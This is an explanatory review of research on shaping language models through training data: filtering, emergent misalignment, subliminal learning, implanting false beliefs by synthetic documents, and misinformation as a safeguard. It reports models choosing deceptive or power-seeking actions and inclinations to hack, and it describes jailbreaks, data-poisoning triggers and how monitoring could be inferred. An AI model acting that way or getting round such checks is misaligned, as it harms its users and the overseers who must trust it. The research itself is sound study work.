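The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted, for example by deceiving them or gaining power. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and the team wrote synthetic documents only about the situations in the article questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. Choosing at random would give 50%.

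| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering clearly changed a tendency here, so the hypothesis can't be that filters have no effect on tendencies. The filter removed about the same share of documents as O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, as it had for Maini and colleagues. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read hardly anything about AI systems in high-stakes situations, while the added documents often described an AI that considered the wrong action and rejected it.

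The advantage of the good examples persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning on instructions and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan. However, some models trained on such stories only near the end of pretraining stayed more misaligned.

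Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining took about a tenth as much synthetic text as including them throughout. The rate after fine-tuning was 15.2% with the late examples, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average scores on general tests fell by two to four percentage points in the models with good examples.

These results come from one training run per model and a simple test. A model could do well by learning to recognise the more cautious of two options, and might still misbehave during a long task with tools. The effects persisted when the team trained the models further on harmless material, but that is a milder challenge than the attacks on the biology filter. Fine-tuning all four models on examples of deception would test the hypothesis better. If the filtered model resisted this training for thousands of steps, that would suggest a missing tendency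 is hard to restore, as a missing fact is.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

A model's conduct can also change without training on that conduct. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects as well. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A filter for text about deceiving users, for example, would not have removed the code.

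Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirm that the misconduct is broad but find that it varies a lot between questions. The model's activations on the questions before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which ones it would answer badly afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for the training prompts and the test questions in similar ways. The researchers tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, hoping to get a model that learned the task without misbehaving elsewhere, but no schedule gave a clearly better result at a similar training loss.

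The hypothesis predicts this for tendencies. The model could already misbehave, and the narrow task changed how readily it did so. Tice and colleagues also found that including good examples in pretraining did not reduce emergent misalignment.

The evidence about the effect of filtering is weaker, because the models had presumably read a great deal about misconduct in pretraining. Narrow fine-tuning might cause less misalignment in a model that had read almost nothing about it. If such a model became just as misaligned, that would be strong evidence that filtering can't prevent the tendency.

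### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported an even stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often gave the teacher's.

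In Nief and colleagues' experiments with wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. When the team used the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) in both training and testing, the figure rose to as much as 50.4%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it rose to as much as 97.9%. But when they trained with the default prompt and tested with a blank one, it reached only 13.1%. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of fine-tuning with an adapter and an unreliable way to pass on a trait.

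Later studies disagree about the conditions subliminal learning needs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same parameters, because otherwise the same pattern in the numbers would correspond to different traits in each. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts both this argument and Nief and colleagues' conclusion. It found that teacher and student need not share starting parameters, training data, size or design, and that adapters were not necessary. Some of its experiments trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. This may explain part of the disagreement.

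Students also pick up their teachers' traits imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's animal, colour or other trait. This happened whether the teacher loved or hated the thing. In text, however, students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

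So far this fits the hypothesis, since a preference is vague and a model can acquire it from unrelated text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it reports that training on numbers can pass on skills. Students trained on a teacher's unrelated output improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also partly learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, and those outputs are as arbitrary as any fact about a virus. That second effect was significant only when students trained on the teacher's probabilities rather than on sampled numbers, and students never matched their teachers. Letter counting is weaker evidence, because the students could already do it to some extent. If a student learned an invented recipe from ordinary sampled numbers, there would be a large exception to the claim that developers can withhold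 precise facts by removing the documents that state them.

The exception would apply only to text written by a model that already had the knowledge, not to human-written web pages. But a developer who carefully filters a corpus and then adds text generated by a model trained on unfiltered data might put back some of what the filter removed.

### When harm needs both skill and inclination

To persuade, deceive or hack, a model must be both able and willing to do so. Whether a developer should target the ability or the willingness depends on where the danger comes from. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can fine-tune it to comply, so a lack of ability is the only obstacle that might last. If the worry is that a model will deceive its users unprompted, making it less willing to deceive could be enough.

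Persuasion is probably the hardest of these skills to filter out. Speeches, advertisements and letters of complaint all show how to persuade, and persuasion depends little on rare facts, so a filter would have to remove a large part of ordinary writing. No one seems to have published an attempt. Tice and colleagues included flattery and deception in their test, and their results suggest that examples of good behaviour could make a model less inclined to manipulate people, though this would not stop a propagandist who had retrained the model.

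Deception is similar, because any model that can write fiction can produce a plausible falsehood. But deceiving a particular monitoring system may require knowing how it works, and those details are more like the facts in a biology paper. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since a model could use them to infer when someone is watching. As with biology, filtering might keep the details out of the model's parameters, but the model could still find them in a prompt or a search result. A developer could combine this filter with added training examples of honest behaviour.

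A filter can plausibly keep the details of one software flaw out of the training data, but general hacking skill comes largely from ordinary code, and Moonshot's restrictions only partly reduced it. The inclination to hack seems even harder to control through the subject matter of the training data. In *Beyond Owls*, student models trained only on numbers from a teacher inclined to hack tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes of a game-winning task. A developer who uses one model to generate training data for another would therefore have to check how the first model behaves as well as what it writes.

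## Can a model be made to believe something false?

Developers can also teach a model things that are false. Most cake recipes call for baking at about 350°F (177°C). Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on thousands of documents that give the standard temperature as 450°F (232°C). When one of these models reasoned at length about the temperature, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

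Researchers implant false beliefs mainly to study models, for instance to see how one behaves when it doesn't believe it is being tested. Some also hope to replace hazardous knowledge with falsehoods. Both uses require the model to act on the false claim, not just recite it.

### What counts as a belief

Here, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true. One answer can't establish that, because a model that answers "450°F" when asked directly may still write 350°F in a recipe. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could easily check, and that the main problem in this field is how to measure those tendencies.

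Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. For the cake claim, they did the following:

- They asked direct questions about baking.
- They set tasks that depended on the temperature without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven, recommending safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. (Ovens that run hotter may wear out sooner.)
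- They challenged the model. They told it that it had just trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or had a second model argue with it for four turns.
- They checked whether the model's activations for the claim resembled its activations for true statements.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. The team discarded answers that didn't clearly fit either, so the scores don't show how often training only made a model's answers vague.

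### Building a false world out of documents

The method that worked best was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described it in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues adapted it. It has four steps:

1. **Describe the false world.** The researchers start with several paragraphs about a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, including why this works and what follows from it.
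2. **Generate the documents.** A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes particular documents of each type, writes them, and finally criticises and revises them. One might be a chapter for culinary students and another a news story about a bakery's new ovens.
3. **Train the model.** The researchers fine-tune an existing chat model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining, but change only a small set of added parameters. They mix in the same number of ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each generated document, which the model reads but doesn't learn to predict.
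4. **Test the model.** They ask the questions and set the tasks described above, without the tag.

For each fact, the team used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and would have cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. In most experiments, the team implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

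The documents didn't have to look real. The team started with poor ones, some with unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents match the description of the false world more closely, or state its claims more directly, strengthened the model's belief much more than making them look more realistic did. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular made no difference.

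The variety of the documents mattered more, but only for some tests. Training on paraphrases of a single description was enough for the model to answer direct questions with the false claim, but the model was much more likely to use the claim in related reasoning when it was trained on the same number of documents of many different kinds. Berglund and colleagues had found a similar need for variety with their invented chatbots.

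The belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Repeating a smaller set of documents also worked for more plausible claims, but less well for implausible ones. In one case, the rate of belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the team replaced 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones.

### Which falsehoods take hold

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims of four kinds. The last column describes a strict test of whether a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements.

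| Kind of claim | Example | Belief after training on documents | Could the classifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Strong, but the claims were often plausible to begin with | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Strong, even under challenge | In two of five cases |
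| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly strong, even under challenge | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker, and often gave way under challenge | Yes |

A claim was easier to implant if the model already found it fairly likely. The probability the model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training predicted about 60% of the variation in most of the later belief scores. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the scores much less well.

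Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted claims, except for the egregious ones, in tasks that depended on them. The training documents were in English, but the models gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

These results don't show that the models worked out new consequences of a claim. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the team asked the model to estimate tuition revenue for certain graduate programmes, it cited a brain-scan study and a hedge fund's success, both invented details from the original description. The model applied the claim to a new question, but mostly by repeating what it had trained on. Balesni and colleagues found that models could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning, so the models here may rely heavily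 on documents that spell out a claim's consequences.

The claims were also fairly self-contained, whereas political views are more diffuse. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations changed their answers less on questions further from the training topics, but still affected their behaviour on a task that measured gender bias.

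### Arguing with the model

Most of the implanted beliefs persisted when challenged directly. Belief fell only slightly when the model was told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. When a second model pointed out contradictions, the trained models often responded with counterarguments that cited details from the false world.

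The egregious claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We can't simply say that the model believes or disbelieves the claim, because whether it treats the claim as true depends on the task.

Longer reasoning did little to weaken implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. Belief didn't consistently fall, and the model changed its mind mid-reasoning at most 10% of the time. They suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they already believe. Future models could learn to do this, so the result may not last. Larger models held implanted beliefs at least as strongly as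 smaller ones, across a range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The team also looked for signs of belief in the model's activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. For most claims, it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

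The probe gave a similar result when the team only put the false claim in the prompt. But those models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so a "true" reading on this probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

For the stricter test in the table, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and included another 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe had to distinguish the implanted falsehoods from both kinds of true fact, and it did so for most of them.

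However, a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the team thinks the probe may have relied on this. The probe also responded to whether a statement seemed normal.

### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model discounts training documents that are labeled as fake, as a human reader normally would. In one version, they began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another, they added a summary of the claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. In a third, they called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

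The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models could understand the warnings. When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the words in a document, and the warning doesn't change the words that follow it. If the document says that cakes bake at 450°F, a model that associates cakes with 450°F will predict the text better, with or without the warning. The model could learn to give that temperature only after a warning, but its training would have to reward that distinction, for example by including many documents without warnings that say 350°F.

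One change did prevent the belief. The team trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction that gave the false description, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it no longer gave the false answers. They suggest the training affected how the model plays a role, not how it normally answers.

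A simpler explanation is that the model had little need to store the false claims because it could copy them from the instruction. But this can't easily account for the whole effect, because the longer warning also summarised the claims, and the model still believed them. The format seems to matter too. The same kind of instruction reduced belief when the team placed it above documents, but stopped belief completely only in conversations.

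Teaching a model about synthetic document fine-tuning beforehand did not protect it either. After training on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method, the model believed the implanted false claims as strongly as it did without that training.

All these experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show how labelled falsehoods affect a model during pretraining, when it would also be trained on many accurate documents on the same subject. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on text with known errors shouldn't rely on a warning to stop the model from learning those errors.

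### Editing parameters and ripple effects

A developer can also try to find where a model stores a fact and overwrite it, instead of training the model on thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a leading method of this kind. It treats a matrix of parameters as a store of key-value pairs. The key is the model's activation when it has just read the subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", and the value is what the model should retrieve, such as "350°F".

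A simplified edit shows how this works. Suppose the matrix **W** turns the key *k* into the old value *v*, and the developer wants it to give the new value *v′*. Adding this change to the matrix is enough:

change to **W** = (*v′* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

For a different question, whose activation is *q*, the result then changes by

(*v′* − *v*) × (*k* · *q*) / (*k* · *k*)

If *k* = (1, 0) and a reworded question gives *q* = (0.6, 0.8), the reworded question gets only 60% of the change. A question about bakery budgets might give *q* = (0, 1), and then nothing changes. How much the edit affects another question depends on how similar that question's activations are to the key, not on whether its answer depends on the fact. AlphaEdit adds a constraint to protect other stored facts, but it still links a particular subject to a particular value.

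This helps explain why edits often fail to produce ripple effects, the changes to other facts that should follow from an edit. If cakes bake at 450°F, recipes, baking times and advice about burns may also have to change. RippleEdits, a dataset by Cohen and colleagues for testing these effects, includes the false claim that the abolitionist Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. A model that accepted this should also stop giving Maryland as her birthplace.

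When a model is taught a false claim, it isn't always clear which of its other beliefs should change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. A single edit doesn't specify these consequences. Synthetic document fine-tuning specifies them in the initial description, so that the documents can teach them along with the claim.

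Slocum and colleagues therefore turned every clause in their descriptions into a separate edit. The edited models still did badly on all the main kinds of test, often learning one part of a story but not using it elsewhere. Making many more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. A short edit such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" leaves out which amendment passed, but adding that context changes the activation used as the key and makes the edit less precise.

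The comparison somewhat disadvantages parameter editing, which researchers designed for short facts about a single subject. The method may still be useful for correcting one answer, but these results suggest it is a poor way to make a model believe a connected set of claims.

### Putting the false claim in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's answer is to tell it the false claim in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best one. Models given these prompts used the claims in related tasks about as well as models trained on documents, but often abandoned the claims when challenged.

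Training on documents has the opposite drawback, because each new set of claims needs another training run. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They wrote documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact between the markers before each document. The model learned to continue with text that took the fact for granted. They then tested it on facts absent from its training data.

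A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. Over that range, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about ten percentage points on average.

These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was lower, but it still rose from about 16% after 100 training facts to about 60% after 4,000.

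Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised scores on several tests, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning where the claim came from. The model's beliefs were also easier to argue away than those of models trained on a single fact. In one test where a user objected twice to the model's answer, the original model held on to the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the newly trained model before reinforcement learning and 55% after.

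The method worked less well on a larger model. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. It mostly followed the prompt openly, which the researchers were trying to avoid.

They looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into words. They counted how many of the ten strongest words at each point were ones such as "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words when it had just read a false fact between the markers, and 0.007 for a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one, so the false fact no longer stood out.

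Other results weaken this evidence of belief. In the trained model, the count didn't predict which facts the model would defend when the user objected (the correlation was 0.03). Training also lowered the count for false statements placed elsewhere in the prompt, from 1.74 to just over 0.3, so it may have made the model less inclined to flag any falsehood in its prompt.

### Side effects and readable traces

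Training a model to believe one false thing can also make it more likely to rate unrelated, invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some inventions the models could not have read about, such as "the Ondari River". The original model gave these inventions an average 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34% for models that had each trained on documents about a single false fact, and 12% for the model trained to believe facts in its prompt. All the models remained confident that real things were real.

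Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (May 2026) describes how the organisation adapted the standard method for its own work. Sutradhar and Roger cite it among the evidence that such training can make a model worse in ways unrelated to the implanted fact.

A model may also bring up the implanted subject too often. Slocum and colleagues trained one to believe a false account of how an American drug for ALS won approval, and it sometimes mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web text and the short tag to the training greatly reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Such frequent mentions may also have helped the models in the tests of related reasoning, since a model that keeps mentioning a claim will often seem to be applying it.

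Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the ones researchers had implanted. This probably worked because the generated documents so often described their claims as surprising. Beliefs implanted with more matter-of-fact documents might be harder to detect this way.

The training also leaves traces that researchers can read in the activations, even when the text has nothing to do with the implanted claim. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of random web text and compared their activations at each of the first five tokens:

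trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The researchers converted this difference into words, which included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model trained on the cake claim. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. When they then asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

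Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. Twenty of the models had been trained on documents that implanted false facts, and the rest had other kinds of narrow fine-tuning. The agent, which could also ask the models five questions, identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have these results did so for only 39%. Finding the exact false claims was harder. For the cake model in their example, the agent noticed the emphasis on technical cooking instructions but scored only 3 out of 5.

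The team thinks the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can predict them better by keeping that subject active constantly. When the team removed the trace from the activations, three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting the generated documents. Two of the models became better at predicting ordinary web text, while the third became slightly worse, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its activations more.

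Mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces because always predicting text about cakes no longer improves the model's predictions during training. The team added between 4,000 and 80,000 web documents to the 40,000 generated ones. Even 4,000 greatly reduced the traces, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject.

The added text also weakened the implanted beliefs. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web documents were enough to reduce the traces to the level of an ordinary model, but the model also gave the false answers less often. Belief fell less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Slocum and colleagues found that equal amounts of web text and generated documents, together with the tag, had little effect on belief, but their main model had 70 billion parameters. Larger models may keep a false belief better while training on other text. If so, results from the small models would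 overstate how much belief a developer has to give up to hide the traces.

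## Can false information replace hazardous knowledge?

A developer who can make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F could also try to make it believe a wrong account of a dangerous procedure. Someone who got past the model's refusals would then receive confident instructions that don't work, and might spend weeks following them. If the model simply lacked the information, that person might notice the gap and look elsewhere.

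A model can fail to give a correct procedure even if it is wrong about only some of the steps. With an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong about each of ten steps, it gets the whole procedure right only about 11% of the time. A single error could be enough to make the procedure fail if the user can't find it. Casper and colleagues see false beliefs as a possible addition to refusal training and unlearning, and want researchers to demonstrate their use against specific, realistic risks.

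### A petrol bomb made with orange juice

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They fine-tuned it on generated documents with false information about making a poison, an illegal drug and a petrol bomb, and about breaking into a high-security laboratory. The fine-tuned model still refused at first when the team asked for help with these tasks.

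The team then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, containing 400 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. The fine-tuned model then answered the harmful requests, but almost always with the false information. One recipe for a petrol bomb, for example, listed orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves as ingredients.

They also tried an algorithm that searches for text that will make a model comply. After 250 steps, it had failed on the original Haiku but worked on the fine-tuned versions, which gave false answers every time. The training therefore seems to have weakened the refusals. On HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. If that score is the share of requests the model handled safely, unsafe responses rose from 4% to 10%. Weaker refusals matter because the model presumably still had accurate knowledge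 of every dangerous subject outside the chosen four.

The models' general abilities stayed about the same, and versions trained on false chemistry did no worse on college chemistry questions. Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as a simplified proof of concept. They didn't test whether more fine-tuning would bring back the true information, which Haiku had presumably learned in pretraining. For a stricter test, they suggest fine-tuning a model to distinguish its implanted beliefs from its true ones and checking whether it still fails to do so.

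An attacker who had the model's parameters could similarly find implanted errors that are easy to check in a textbook, train the model to correct those, and see whether it also corrects the ones they can't check. If it does, the false information had only hidden the true information, not replaced it. A developer might prevent this by first filtering the true information out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

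### Two sets of falsified papers

O'Brien and colleagues tried combining filtering with false information. Filtering had made their models harder to retrain, and they expected that teaching the models false biology would make them harder still. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two falsified versions of the 24,453 papers of proxy knowledge that they had used to build their filter. In the subtle version, the changes were not supposed to stand out to a nonexpert. In the blatant version, Claude altered the text radically and repeatedly brought in concepts from high-school cell biology.

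The team mixed these documents into the annealing data. The original papers contain about 150 million tokens, so a rewritten set of the same length would make up about 0.3% of the total. They attacked the resulting models much as they had attacked the filtered ones. For the fine-tuning attacks, they also raised the learning rate gradually at the start, which made the attacks slightly more successful.

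The only benefit of the false documents was that models trained on them seemed to relearn the biology slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. They didn't help against any of the other attacks, and sometimes made the models less resistant. Training on them often raised a filtered model's score for proxy knowledge instead of lowering it. O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding the documents improved on filtering alone.

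Before any fine-tuning, though, the tests could show little benefit from false information, because filtered models already scored close to chance on the cloze questions. A misinformed model would score lower than that only if the false information it had learned matched one of the wrong answers. Otherwise, none of the four answers would match what it had learned, and it would score like a model that knew nothing about the topic. But this can't explain why scores went up.

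A second attempt also failed. The team tried to make small models, pretrained by Maini and colleagues, give useless help with harmful requests. Claude rewrote harmful answers to comply incompetently, and the team trained the models on them. When the team attacked the models and graded their answers to 250 new requests, the training was largely ineffective. This result is weaker evidence about misinformation because the models were learning to answer badly in general, rather than learning a false account of a particular procedure.

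### Test-taking cues, incoherence or leftover truth?

O'Brien and colleagues didn't expect the higher scores, because in theory false biology shouldn't teach a model true biology. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the tests. This fits their earlier finding that filtering also lowered scores on the guessable questions. If guessing well depends partly on having read about biology, falsified papers could restore some of that ability.

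The results fit this explanation less well. If the false papers mainly helped models exploit the options, they should have raised scores most on multiple-choice questions. But the only sign of a safety benefit was on those questions, during fine-tuning. Cloze questions may also contain cues, though. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, and a model trained on more virology may be better at predicting which technical terms belong together, even if it hasn't learned the fact.

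O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the models never formed coherent false beliefs, because Claude falsified each document separately. Suppose a hundred documents say that a village thickens its soup with almonds, and a language model rewrites each one separately. Some versions will say breadcrumbs, others flour or potato. A model trained on all of them learns that the soup has a thickener, but gets no consistent false answer about which one.

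Slocum and colleagues avoided this by basing all their documents on one detailed description of a false world. Even then, it usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents for the model to treat a claim as true. There are only about 19 falsified papers for each question in WMDP-Bio.

Incoherence could explain why the models didn't acquire false beliefs, but not why their scores rose, since contradictory claims should leave a model no better informed. Familiarity with biology could explain the rise, so both explanations may be right.

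The falsified papers may also have kept some true information. To avoid making a nonexpert suspicious, a rewrite has to leave much of the paper intact, including definitions and names of techniques, and Claude may also have missed some results it should have changed. The filter had removed papers of this kind, so adding falsified versions could have restored some of the missing knowledge. This problem should be smaller with the blatant version.

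### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by taking several copies of one filtered model and adding a different kind of text to each copy's annealing data, in equal amounts:

- unrelated text;
- accurate papers on harmless biology, with similar vocabulary and style;
- hazard-related papers falsified one at a time, as before;
- the same falsified papers with every altered statement cut out;
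- documents that all describe the same false world.

The researchers would also need a better test. Each question would offer the true answer, a falsehood from the documents, and two wrong answers that the documents don't contain. The researchers would also ask the same questions without options, and record how often each model gave the implanted falsehood.

If harmless biology raised the scores as much as the falsified papers did, familiarity with the subject would explain the rise. If only the falsified papers raised the scores, and still did so with the altered statements removed, they had probably kept some true information. If coherence matters, the copy of the model trained on papers describing the same false world should give the implanted falsehood much more often than the copy trained on papers rewritten separately. Fine-tuning all the copies on accurate papers would then show whether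 a coherent false belief slows relearning more than ignorance does.

Coherent documents would take up much more of the training data. For each claim, 2,000 to 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each would total one to five million tokens. Implanting a separate falsehood for each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio would take 1.3 to 6.4 billion tokens, roughly 3% to 13% of the annealing data. The total could be lower if one description covered several related claims.

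No one seems to have published such an experiment as of October 2026. The closest recent work, *DETER*, suppresses knowledge during pretraining without replacing it with a falsehood. At one billion parameters, a suppressed model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone before its predictions matched an unfiltered model's. Active training can therefore add to the effect of filtering, as O'Brien and colleagues had hoped, apparently without inventing false facts.

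### How much false text would it take?

Studies of data poisoning provide indirect evidence. Alber and colleagues reported in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread medical errors. In the same year, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

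Planting a trigger is a much simpler task than replacing a body of knowledge, so these figures don't show that misinforming a model is easy. A trigger can be a phrase that appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, and the model only has to learn how to respond to it, such as by producing gibberish. Nothing else in the corpus contradicts that response. To replace knowledge, a developer has to change the answers to many questions, however users word them. The false answers must agree with one another and outweigh any true text that remains.

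The medical study is closer to what a developer would need, but its measure of success is too weak for a safeguard. It counts an attack as successful if errors become more common, but a safeguard must also keep the user from picking out the right answer. Suppose a soup contains almonds, and a model answers "almonds" 60% of the time and "breadcrumbs" 40% of the time. Someone who asks once has a 40% chance of getting the wrong answer, but someone who asks 101 times and takes the more common answer will be right about 98% of the time.

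This may be why the falsified biology papers failed, even though their share of the annealing data was about 300 times as large as the share that Alber and colleagues replaced. The papers may have made some errors more common without making any one of them the model's usual answer.

Filtering could make it easier for a falsehood to become a model's usual answer. Slocum and colleagues cite research suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data partly by how often each claim appears. This may be one reason their models so readily adopted false accounts of recent events, which no earlier document contradicted. If a filter has removed most of the true documents on a subject, a few thousand consistent false ones might be enough to outweigh the rest. The failure in *Deep Ignorance* is therefore stronger evidence against falsifying papers one at a time than against misinformation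 in general.

### Misleading the wrong people

A model usually can't distinguish a vaccine researcher's question about a virus from one asked by someone who wants to do harm, so both people would get the false answer. The subtle papers were meant to deceive nonexperts, a group that includes most students and patients.

Filtered models also produce false statements, but developers can train them to decline questions on the missing subject, as Rathi and Radford did with some success. A misinformed model is harder to train to decline, because it has learned a false answer as fact.

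Supporters could reply that a developer would falsify only procedures with no legitimate use and leave the surrounding science alone. This would reduce the harm, but the developer might not notice the harm that remained. General chemistry questions, like those Wang and colleagues used, could easily miss an error about one compound. In Alber and colleagues' study, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

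A company that runs its own model could give approved scientists a version without the falsehoods, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model would get the falsehoods.

### Can a developer be open about it?

Implanting a falsehood, unlike leaving a subject out of the training data, means deliberately building a model that will mislead people who trust it. Honesty is also a concern for other safeguards. For example, *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) evaluates the honesty of models after unlearning and proposes ways to improve it.

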